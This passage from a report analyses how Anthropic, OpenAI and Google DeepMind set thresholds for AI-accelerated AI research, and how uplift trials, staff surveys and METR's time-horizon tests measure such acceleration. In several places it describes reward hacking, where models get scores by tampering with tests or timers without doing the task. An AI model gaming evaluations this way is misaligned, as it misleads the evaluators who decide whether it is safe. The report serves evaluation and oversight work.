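Anthropic also commits to delaying development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same kind of argument. It will then delay until its own protection is at least as good as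 theirs. Neither commitment covers the situation that seems most likely, in which several companies are close together and some have weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but the policy doesn't require it to.

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, gives the new approach a mixed review in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It welcomes the risk reports and published safety goals for making the company more transparent, though they still depend largely on self-reporting. It worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but on balance it prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep in practice. This seems a fair judgement for the AI-research threshold, although the threshold now does more to inform the public than to constrain the company.

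### OpenAI's engineer for every researcher, and its factor of 5

OpenAI used to treat self-improvement as part of a broader category called Model Autonomy. In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, it made self-improvement a separate category with two levels.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI thinks this may mean that self-improvement is starting to accelerate, and that by then the company should have made significant progress on the safety research and security needed for the next level.

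OpenAI's High level is a threshold for help to individual researchers, and it corresponds to a small change in the pace of AI progress. If a good assistant doubles a researcher's productivity, overall progress again speeds up by about 16% under the earlier assumptions. The threshold is therefore close to the reading that Anthropic ruled out in version 3.1, but it is defensible because OpenAI uses it as an early milestone. The wording is hard to apply because an assistant who writes excellent code but needs constant instructions would help some researchers a lot and others only a little, and OpenAI does not explain how to add up these effects.

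The only measure OpenAI lists specifically for this level is security, to make the model harder to steal. For models that reach High in cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. This seems backwards, since models that do AI research are used inside the company. OpenAI does list a report on safeguards against misalignment as a potential response when a model at High in any category can also act for long periods without human direction.

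OpenAI's Critical level is for recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. A model can reach this level by meeting either of what OpenAI calls a leading and a lagging indicator. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a model that brings about a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. It must do so "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example is a generation in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024.

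A generation of models is easier to picture than a rate of progress in overall capabilities, but the developer decides how much improvement counts as a generation. A company that released smaller updates more often would appear to have sped up. OpenAI guards against this by asking for progress equivalent to the 2024 step, so somebody still has to decide how much improvement in one year equals a given improvement in another. The model must also cause the faster progress, but OpenAI offers no method for separating its effect from that of extra computing power.

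The leading indicator avoids these difficulties but is vague. OpenAI does not specify how far above human level the agent must be, or at which parts of a scientist's work. The indicator also sets no cost limit, unlike Anthropic's substitution test, so an agent that was brilliant but too expensive to use much could count as Critical without speeding anything up.

Read literally, OpenAI's framework requires a halt at Critical only until the company has worked out what the safeguards should be. But a general rule elsewhere in the framework also requires safeguards to actually reduce the risk enough during development, so it is hard to predict how long a halt would last. For Astra, which reached Critical for cybersecurity, OpenAI partially paused training for two weeks.

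OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets a score for each in advance that would suggest a model may have reached a threshold. A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results, can ask for deeper investigation, and makes a recommendation based on all the evidence. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a competitor has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must then acknowledge the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor.

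This text may soon change. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting it in August 2026, as Astra approached that level. When OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating in September, it still referred to the existing framework. Constantin also reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, which gives some idea of how much extra computing stronger safeguards might need.

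### Google DeepMind's threshold without a number

Google DeepMind also has two levels for AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has led to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the automation level when it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers who improve AI, at roughly comparable cost.

Google does not define "substantially" or say which historical years it means. It could therefore act on a 1.5-fold speed-up that looks dangerous, or decide that a 3-fold speed-up isn't substantial. Even an outsider who knew Google's exact rate of progress couldn't tell whether the company had crossed the threshold.

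Google can use its own rate of progress as evidence because it expects the acceleration to come from more than the model alone, and a test of one model would miss the other sources. But this evidence appears only after the acceleration has begun, and it depends on how well Google uses its models. If Google were slow to reorganise its research around a powerful model, its progress would look normal, even though a thief or competitor with better working methods might get a large speed-up from the same model.

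Google's automation level is easier to reach than Anthropic's substitution test in one respect, since a team is much smaller than a company's entire research staff. But "any team" presumably means whichever team one picks, including those with the hardest jobs, and Google's cost limit is stricter than Anthropic's factor of 5.

At either capability level, Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases a model or uses it internally in high-risk ways. It does not require a halt to development at either level. In 2025 it recommended security at about RAND's level 3 for acceleration and level 4 for automation. The recommendation is higher for automation because a stolen model that automates research would help anybody with enough computing power, while one that only speeds up research is most useful to someone who already has researchers.

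### The thresholds compared

| Threshold | Quantity | Baseline | Number | Duration | Who decides | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: substitution | Work of all research scientists and engineers | Cost of the staff | Within 5 times the cost | None | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Outside review of heavily redacted reports; delay in two situations |
| Anthropic: acceleration | Overall AI capabilities | Expected rate and fastest sustained rate without much AI help | 2 | None | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | As for substitution |
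| OpenAI: High | Help to each researcher | 2024 | One mid-career engineer each | None | Leadership, on advice | Stronger security |
| OpenAI: Critical, leading | Ability of a research agent | Human scientists | None | None | Leadership, on advice | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards |
| OpenAI: Critical, lagging | Time per model generation | 2024 | 5 | Several months | Leadership, on advice | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards |
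| Google: acceleration | AI progress | Historical rates | None | None | Internal governance bodies | Safety case and security |
| Google: automation | Work of any AI research team | Cost of the team | Comparable cost | None | Internal governance bodies | Safety case and stronger security |

Suppose AI made a company's overall progress three times as fast as it had ever been without AI, and progress was still accelerating. Under Anthropic's policy, the company would have crossed the threshold. Under OpenAI's, it would not be Critical unless it also had a superhuman research agent, so without one it could keep the security that High requires. Under Google's, it would probably have crossed the acceleration level, but only Google could say for certain.

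The highest threshold also has the strictest consequence. OpenAI requires a halt at a factor of 5, and is the only one of the three to require one regardless of what its competitors are doing. Anthropic acts at a factor of 2, but mostly by publishing and reviewing. This looks like a trade-off, since a company will find it easier to accept a low threshold if crossing it requires little, and a strict requirement if the threshold seems far away.

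OpenAI is also the only company that requires the speed-up to last, so it won't halt because of one month of unusually fast progress. But this requirement also delays a halt when the speed-up is real. If models are improving five times as fast as in 2024, they will improve as much during a three-month wait for confirmation as they did in 15 months at the 2024 rate.

Other developers have paid less attention to AI research. Amazon's 2025 framework has a threshold for AI that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous frontier models, which is close to Google's automation level. Microsoft's 2025 framework includes AI research among the expert tasks it tracks under "advanced autonomy". Meta's 2025 framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, with no threshold for AI research, and xAI's covered malicious use and loss of control. None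 of the four gave a number for how much AI progress would have to speed up.

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. The scores predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and cover every kind of risk, so they don't measure the quality of the AI-research thresholds in particular. But one of the most common gaps SaferAI found, which applies directly to those thresholds, is that companies rarely specify the level of capability at which they would pause development.

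## What can uplift studies establish?

Some thresholds depend on how much AI helps the people who use it. OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement, for example, concerns how much AI helps each researcher. An uplift study measures this help with an experiment instead of relying on users' impressions.

### How a trial works

The usual design is a randomised trial, much like a trial of a new drug. Suppose a company wants to know whether a model helps its engineers fix software faults. It takes 200 faults and tosses a coin for each one to decide whether the engineer may use AI. Because the faults are split by chance, the two sets should be about equally hard on average, so a large difference in how long they take to fix probably comes from the AI.

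Chance still affects the result, because one fault may take ten minutes and the next three days. The company should report an interval as well as an estimate. Suppose the faults took 20% less time with AI, with a 95% interval from 35% less to 2% more. AI probably helped, but the data are also compatible with no effect. Testing more faults would narrow the interval.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects 33 guidelines for such trials, drawn from fields including medicine, economics and psychology. Several of the threats to validity it covers are old ones that AI makes worse. Participants assigned to work without AI may use it anyway, which hides part of its effect. The developer may update the model during the trial, so early and late participants use different versions. Researchers can limit both problems by keeping the model version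 fixed and checking who used AI.

A trial can also measure the wrong thing. Speed and length are easy to measure, but AI can increase both without improving the work. Even a sound result may not carry over to other people, other tasks or the next model, so the guidelines recommend treating a single trial as evidence about "a specific configuration". This seriously limits the use of trials in setting thresholds, because a trial can take months and the model may be out of date by the end.

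### Developers who felt faster but were slower

METR (2026) has tried twice to measure AI uplift among software developers. The first trial ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers from major open-source projects chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. Most tasks were an hour or two long, and METR decided at random whether the developers could use AI for each one.

Before they knew whether they could use AI on a task, the developers estimated how long it would take with and without AI. On average they expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. Fortune reported that the result surprised both the researchers and the developers.

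The slowdown the trial measured is now out of date. The developers were using early-2025 tools on projects they already knew well, where an assistant probably had less to offer than it would to a newcomer. The trial's finding about self-assessment has held up better. After doing all the work themselves, the developers still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had slowed them down.

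### Why the follow-up probably understates the effect

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks. The last column of the table converts each change in time into a speed, where 1 means no change:

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | 95% interval | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
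| Follow-up, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both intervals from the follow-up include zero, so the data don't show that AI helped. But METR thinks that AI probably did help and that the trial missed much of the benefit because of who took part and which tasks they brought.

More developers than before stayed out of METR's trial because they were unwilling to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably reduced participation too, but METR thinks the main reason was that developers now expected more from AI. The trial was therefore most likely to miss the people who rely on AI most, who are also the most similar to the staff of an AI company.

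Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers withhold tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take five hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to one hour each and makes no difference to the others, so the total falls from 50 hours to 30, a saving of 40%. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining six take 30 hours by hand and 26 with AI, and the measured saving is only 13%.

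The study also had smaller problems. One developer finished none of the tasks on which METR did not allow AI. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they had worked on something else while an AI agent ran.

METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true effect. In a progress report from the same month, METR (2026) went further, writing that the new data suggested recent models speed developers up materially, but it also warned that the method had become unreliable. The data support this warning better than the claim of a speedup, which also relies on what participants told METR in conversation.

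This bias grows as models improve, so the method becomes less accurate just as its results start to matter for setting a threshold. Assigning each developer, rather than each task, to the AI or no-AI condition would stop developers from holding tasks back, but even fewer would agree to give up AI completely.

### A trial on AI research work

Open-source software is only a rough guide to AI research. In July 2026, METR (2026) wrote that the ideal would be to compare researchers' productivity with and without AI, but that an accurate experiment was very difficult to run. In November it tried a workaround in a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), which randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing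 AI model further training) run as fast as possible. People with Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

METR did not require anyone to work without AI, so people who depend on it had less reason to refuse to take part. METR also chose the tasks, so participants could not hold any back. It counted only the hours a person was actively working, which avoids confusion over how to count the time an agent works alone. But a laboratory also has to wait for its agents and its experiments. If a person works half as long and the agent runs all night, the project may not finish any sooner.

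Because this design uses another AI model as the baseline, the 1.8 measures only the speedup from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5. Another trial would need to measure how much Opus 4.6 helps compared with no AI. If it made people twice as fast on the same task, people with Fable 5 would be about 3.6 times as fast as people without AI. But multiplying the two factors is valid only if both trials measure the time to reach the same result, because AI may help a lot with easy improvements and much less with hard ones.

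The task also suits AI because its goal is fixed in advance and a computer can check the score. It resembles the test in which Claude, working alone, made a small training program run about 52 times as fast. According to Anthropic, a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make that program four times as fast, and as recently as May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged only about a threefold speedup. Anthropic reports that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing which goals to pursue, a part of research that a trial on a fixed task doesn't measure.

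### What staff surveys measure

AI companies often survey people instead of running a trial, because surveys are much quicker. Anthropic's fourfold estimate comes from a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026. Respondents estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the median answer was probably too high, partly because of METR's results with developers.

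In February 2026, Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In its original review, METR (2026) had found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence.

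Even in a large survey, the measured uplift depends on what people are asked to estimate. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. The median worker reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR worded the question.

People can give both answers honestly, because they change what they work on when some tasks come to take much less effort. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one type of error in Anthropic's systems, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But nobody would have spent four years on those fixes, so Claude did not free up four years of staff time for the company's other work.

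METR (2026) argues that the true gain in value should lie between the speed-up on the tasks people used to do and the speed-up on the tasks they do now. For example, someone might spend one hour of an eight-hour day making charts and seven on other work. AI then makes charts ten times as fast to produce but doesn't help with the rest. The old day's work now takes 7.1 hours, so the speed-up on old tasks is about 1.1. But because charts are now so quick to make, this person spends half of the day on them. Without AI, the new day's work would take 44 hours, 40 of them on charts, so the speed-up on new tasks is 5.5.

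The gain in value is at least 1.1, because this person could have kept the old mix of tasks and presumably changed it for something better. It is at most 5.5, because anyone with 44 hours and no AI could have produced the same charts, and probably would have found a better use for the time. A survey that doesn't specify which tasks it means could get any answer in this range.

People also seem to misjudge the gain, whichever tasks they have in mind. In METR's 2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. If Anthropic's staff overestimated their speed by the same proportion as those developers, their estimated fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold. This is only an illustration, because the error comes from 16 people using early tools, and METR knows of no other study that has measured both the perceived and the actual effect on the same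 people.

METR found other signs that people overestimate. It looked closely at the seven respondents who gave at least two answers of tenfold or more to its questions about value. It found public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain. METR's own employees, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects that this knowledge made them more accurate, though it might also have made them too cautious.

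METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or people who study productivity instead of the researchers themselves. It also hopes to survey the same people again. They estimated that AI increased the value of their work twofold as of March 2026, and predicted that this would rise to 2.5-fold by March 2027. A later survey could compare that prediction with what they report then.

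### What eight times as much code means

Counting output avoids relying on people's impressions. Anthropic can measure the eightfold increase in its engineers' code from its own records, but the baseline is a little unclear. Anthropic gives it as 2021–2025 in one place and 2024 in another, although output was already climbing in 2025.

The larger problem is that AI writes extra lines to do the same job. Kwa used METR's 2025 trial to estimate how many. The ten developers who finished tasks both with and without access to AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task when they had access, with an interval from 1.2 to 2.6. They were a small group using early tools, so the figure may be quite different at Anthropic today.

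Taken at face value, though, these results show that counting lines of code can be very misleading. With AI, each task took 1.19 times as long and produced about 1.8 times as many lines, so per hour the developers wrote about 50% more code but finished about 16% fewer tasks. A manager who counted lines would have reported a large speed-up. The developers also felt that AI had sped them up, though by less.

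Wordiness can't explain all of Anthropic's increase. According to Kwa, output per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of this period, and Kwa doubts that the newer models are much wordier than the ones they replaced.

Nate Rush, who worked on METR's 2025 trial, is more sceptical. If AI uses 1.5 times as many lines for the same work and about half of the code has very little value, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 2.5-fold. By Kwa's method, this would make researchers only about 1.6 times as productive. Anthropic could narrow the disagreement by checking how much of the new code is useful, but a better count would still measure an input to AI progress rather than the progress itself.

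### Why a biological pass mark is easier to set

Trials that test whether AI helps people make biological weapons have the same basic design. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend comparing people who have only ordinary tools, such as web search, with people who also have the AI. They also recommend testing the AI alone, to show whether the people contribute anything. Their main measure is the score of people with AI divided by the score of people without it, which Anthropic has also used in its uplift trials. Researchers can't ask participants to build a weapon, so they give them a safe stand-in task.

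Before the trial starts, the company can decide what result would worry it. Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example. If novices score 12 out of 100 with web search and 42 with AI, the ratio of the AI score to the web search score is 3.5, so the model is below that threshold.

The ratio has weaknesses as a pass mark. Novices who improved from 2 to 10 would reach a ratio of 5 even if work that scored 10 was useless, while novices who improved from 25 to 90 would reach only 3.6, although they might be far more dangerous. An absolute score seems safer, and it is possible here because the task represents a step towards the harm. Experts can judge roughly how good the work must be for the real step to succeed, and a company can set the mark below that level to leave a safety margin.

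The stand-in task may still predict performance on the real task poorly. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using a stand-in only if it predicts at least a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks, which would leave up to three quarters unexplained. This makes measurement difficult, but everyone at least agrees on what they are trying to measure.

No expert can say in the same way how much faster a fine-tuning script has to become before it is dangerous, because faster scripts lead to harm only through later models, and only if the rest of the research keeps up. A threshold for AI research has to be worked out backwards from the pace of progress, and published estimates of the productivity gain that would double this pace range from 3.5 to 40. Even a perfect trial of productivity would therefore leave disagreement about the threshold. If it found that AI makes researchers four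 times as productive, research would be going more than twice as fast by Kwa's estimate. The pace of overall progress would not quite have doubled by Redwood Research's estimate, and would be nowhere near doubling by Anthropic's.

### From a group of people to the pace of a field

A good trial can establish how much a particular model helps particular people with a particular task, which is close to what OpenAI's High threshold requires. OpenAI could give some of its researchers the model and others a mid-career engineer as an assistant, ask both groups to otherwise use only the tools of 2024, and compare what they achieve. This comparison would match the wording of the threshold, though the researchers might refuse to take part.

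Trials could also test whether AI speeds up safety research as much as the work that makes models more capable. The case for treating faster research as dangerous depends partly on the assumption that safety research speeds up less. Chan and colleagues list randomised trials as one way to track this difference, but note that staff surveys and tests of the models alone take much less effort.

The pace of a whole laboratory is harder to measure because its members affect each other's work. Suppose one engineer in ten uses AI and writes three times as much code. The reviewers can handle the extra work, and a trial finds a large benefit. When all ten engineers do the same, code piles up waiting for review, as has happened at Anthropic, and much of the benefit disappears. Experiments can also pile up if everyone wants more computing power at once. A trial can also underestimate the benefit, since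 a company that reorganised its work around AI might gain far more than people who use it for an afternoon. Measuring these effects would require several similar laboratories, some of which agreed not to use AI, and companies are unlikely to volunteer for this.

New models also appear faster than anyone can run trials on them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using earlier trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then predicting each new model's uplift from its scores. Evaluators would run new trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift passed a set level. This would save months, but the prediction could fail for a model that people use in a new way, such as one that works overnight without supervision.

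Evaluators need other evidence for the pace of progress itself. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that, for its assessment of Anthropic between August and October 2026, METR examined the performance of released and unreleased models, the company's data on computing power and staffing, employee surveys, and about 15 interviews.

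## What do measures of task length establish?

An uplift study needs people who are willing to work without AI, and fewer and fewer are. Evaluators can avoid this problem by testing the model alone on tasks of different lengths. The best-known measure from such tests is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task.

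### From human hours to one number

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so a task that one person finishes in one hour and another in four hours counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the time someone took while checking that the task worked.

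The AI model then tries each task six times, using software tools, and a computer scores the results. METR also checks for reward hacking, which means getting the score without doing the task, for example by tampering with the test. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before METR finalizes the scores.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. If t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success is

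1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model tries ten tasks of each length, six times each:

| Human time | Successes in 60 runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 53 | 88% |
| 30 minutes | 48 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 40 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 20 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 12 | 20% |

A curve with b = 1 fits these results almost perfectly. It crosses 80% at 30 minutes and 50% at two hours, although none of the tasks is two hours long. The same model therefore has a horizon of 30 minutes or two hours, depending on the success rate required.

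The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people take. AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Researchers who learned which tasks it always completed could get much better than 50% reliability by delegating only those.

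### Twelve hours, or somewhere between 5 and 66

METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) then enlarged the task set. This hardly changed the long-run doubling time, but it cut the estimate for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131, which made recent progress look about a quarter faster.

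By February 2026 the best models were close to the top of the range that METR's tasks could measure. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. About a month earlier, Cotra had guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revised that guess as much too low. Cotra didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, though. The task set had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The few remaining failures determine where the curve crosses 50%, so a little luck on a few tasks can change the estimate a lot.

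The human times are also least well supported for the longest tasks. Of the 228 tasks in the enlarged set, 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

With so few hard tasks left, choices in the analysis also matter more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older models less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how errors in the human times affect the results. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.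 The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally does not change the trend. But the trend could be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

Doubling the length of task an AI can complete may also require more improvement at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used METR's tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take about 2, but that difficulty rises steadily after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model family passing through this easier range could appear to accelerate even if its underlying ability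 was growing at a constant rate.

### A proposal to halt at two months

The time horizon is still an attractive basis for a threshold. It is one number, in a unit that a minister or board member can understand. The times METR uses come from people working without the model, so the baseline doesn't shift as a company comes to depend on AI. METR can reuse those times for every new model, and an evaluation typically takes one to two weeks, whereas an uplift trial can take months. Outsiders can run the test without seeing the company's staffing or computing records, but they need access to the model, which only the developer can grant before release.

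In May 2026, a critic of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement proposed replacing it with a time horizon. OpenAI would halt when the 50% horizon, measured by an independent body, passed two months. The critic reasoned that a good researcher needs about two months, without AI, to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, would accept. The critic admitted that the exact length was somewhat arbitrary and cared more about having a concrete commitment in advance.

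Even this simple rule is ambiguous, because two months could mean full-time work, about 345 hours, or calendar time, about 1,460 hours. The difference is about two doublings, or nine months at METR's rate of one doubling every 131 days. The proposal assumes a doubling every 3.5 months and allows roughly two years before the threshold is reached. At that rate, task length starting from 12 hours would reach 1,460 hours in about two years, but would reach 345 hours in only about 17 months. Since METR counts working time, 345 hours is the natural reading.

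The wide interval for Opus 4.6 also makes the date uncertain. At 131 days per doubling, a model family that started from 12 hours in February 2026 would reach 345 hours around November 2027. It would get there in December 2026 if it started from 66 hours, and in April 2028 if it started from 5.3 hours. A threshold that might be one month or 17 months away gives a company little help in planning.

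Building the test would be expensive. If METR wanted 20 two-month tasks with three successful human attempts at each, it would need 20,700 hours of skilled work, or about ten years for one person, not counting failed attempts. It would also need some longer tasks, because fitting a curve that crosses 50% at two months requires failures beyond that point. Participants would have to work without AI for two months, and METR has already had trouble finding developers willing to do without it for tasks that take an afternoon.

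METR could instead rely on estimated times, as it now mostly does for its longest tasks. But the proposal depends on the level of the horizon, which ErnestScribbler found to be the fragile part of the measurement. An error of a factor of 2.3 would make the crossing about five months earlier or later.

METR also wants long tasks to be ones in which each step depends on the last, such as debugging a system where every repair reveals a new fault. It does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. Two-month projects with dependent steps exist, but most also involve talking to colleagues, changing the goal halfway and deciding when the result is good enough. Removing these parts makes the task easier to score but less like research.

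### Tidy tasks and untidy research

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear success criteria that a computer can check. It warns that real work is much messier, and reports that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. This was already visible in the 2025 paper, in which no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out. Those models are long out of date, so the figure is little evidence of what AI can do now, but the gap between tidy and messy work remains.

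Kinniment and colleagues tried to measure it in November 2026 by adding much longer tasks and tasks that required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but they kept improving exponentially at coding. Designing an evaluation is similar to writing the conference paper that inspired the two-month threshold, because a paper succeeds only if experts find it worth reading. A model could therefore pass two months on METR's coding tasks and still be unable to write such a paper.

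Companies have begun to publish figures from real work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the share of delegated research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without anyone stepping in:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula turns these into rough horizons, if we treat all the tasks in a group as having the length at the middle of its range. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% result is fragile because it extends a curve fitted to long tasks down to very short ones. Still, the same data can support a claim of rapid progress or of almost none, depending on which horizon is used. Researchers had also changed what they delegated, so some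 of the improvement may come from people choosing tasks better.

Naam (2026), a critic of forecasts based on METR's chart, emphasizes this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam estimates from a capability index that the best model of 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. That is 133 times the figure for real work inside OpenAI, which implies that the OpenAI figure is about 12 minutes. When Naam compares the same models on both scales, the ratio falls to 33, and for Google it is 41.

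These ratios probably exaggerate the difference in ability. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation well beyond the range METR considered reliable in May. METR's human times come from people new to the task, while a company's own researchers know the project and would finish the same job sooner. Some delegated tasks may also be impossible, as Naam discusses. If a quarter of the requests were impossible, no model could reach an 80% success rate at any length. Even so, a ratio of 33 is about five doublings, and these objections would have to explain nearly all of it before a horizon measured on tidy tasks could be used in place of one measured on real research.

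OpenAI has already used task length as a milestone. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents were completing about a third of delegated tasks of four to eight hours. Both can be true, because an agent can complete some tasks of a few days without completing half of them. A threshold based on task length has to specify the success rate and where the tasks come from, or a company could honestly report being on either side of it.

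### When the model outgrows the test

A fixed set of tasks is most useful for ruling out capabilities. A model that fails at well-defined tasks lasting a day is very unlikely to manage messy ones lasting a month, so it probably can't replace a research staff. Evaluators could rely on this argument as long as models kept failing the day-long tasks.

Once a model passes nearly every task, an evaluator can no longer use its score to show that it is below a threshold. If the longest tasks take 16 hours, a model that could do 20-hour tasks and one that could do 500-hour tasks would get almost the same score, so the evaluator couldn't rule out that either had reached a threshold of two months. The high score doesn't show that a model has reached the threshold either, because the tasks are shorter and tidier than the work that matters.

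Anthropic's own suite of AI research tasks had this problem by April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview exceeded it. In one task, Claude made a small training program run about 52 times as fast. A fourfold speedup on that task represents up to a day of skilled work, but it is far from clear how much work a 52-fold speedup represents. Each further gain is usually harder to find than the last, which suggests a great deal of human work, but a single clever trick could account for much of the speedup.

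Reward hacking makes high scores even harder to interpret. A model can score well by tampering with the timer, without making anything faster, and reviewers have to read what it did to catch this. That may take only minutes for a short task, but in a project of several weeks the model has many more chances to take shortcuts and reviewers have much more to read.

Adding longer tasks lets the test rule out capabilities again, but only until models can complete those tasks too. Horizons double every 131 days, so making the longest tasks four times as long keeps the test useful for less than nine more months. Timing people on each new task also takes four times as many hours, so every extension takes more work than the last and adds the same amount of time.

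### From task length to an acceleration factor

Even if an evaluator measured a two-month time horizon on realistic tasks, with a narrow confidence interval, that would not show how much faster the laboratory was working, partly because someone has to check the AI's output.

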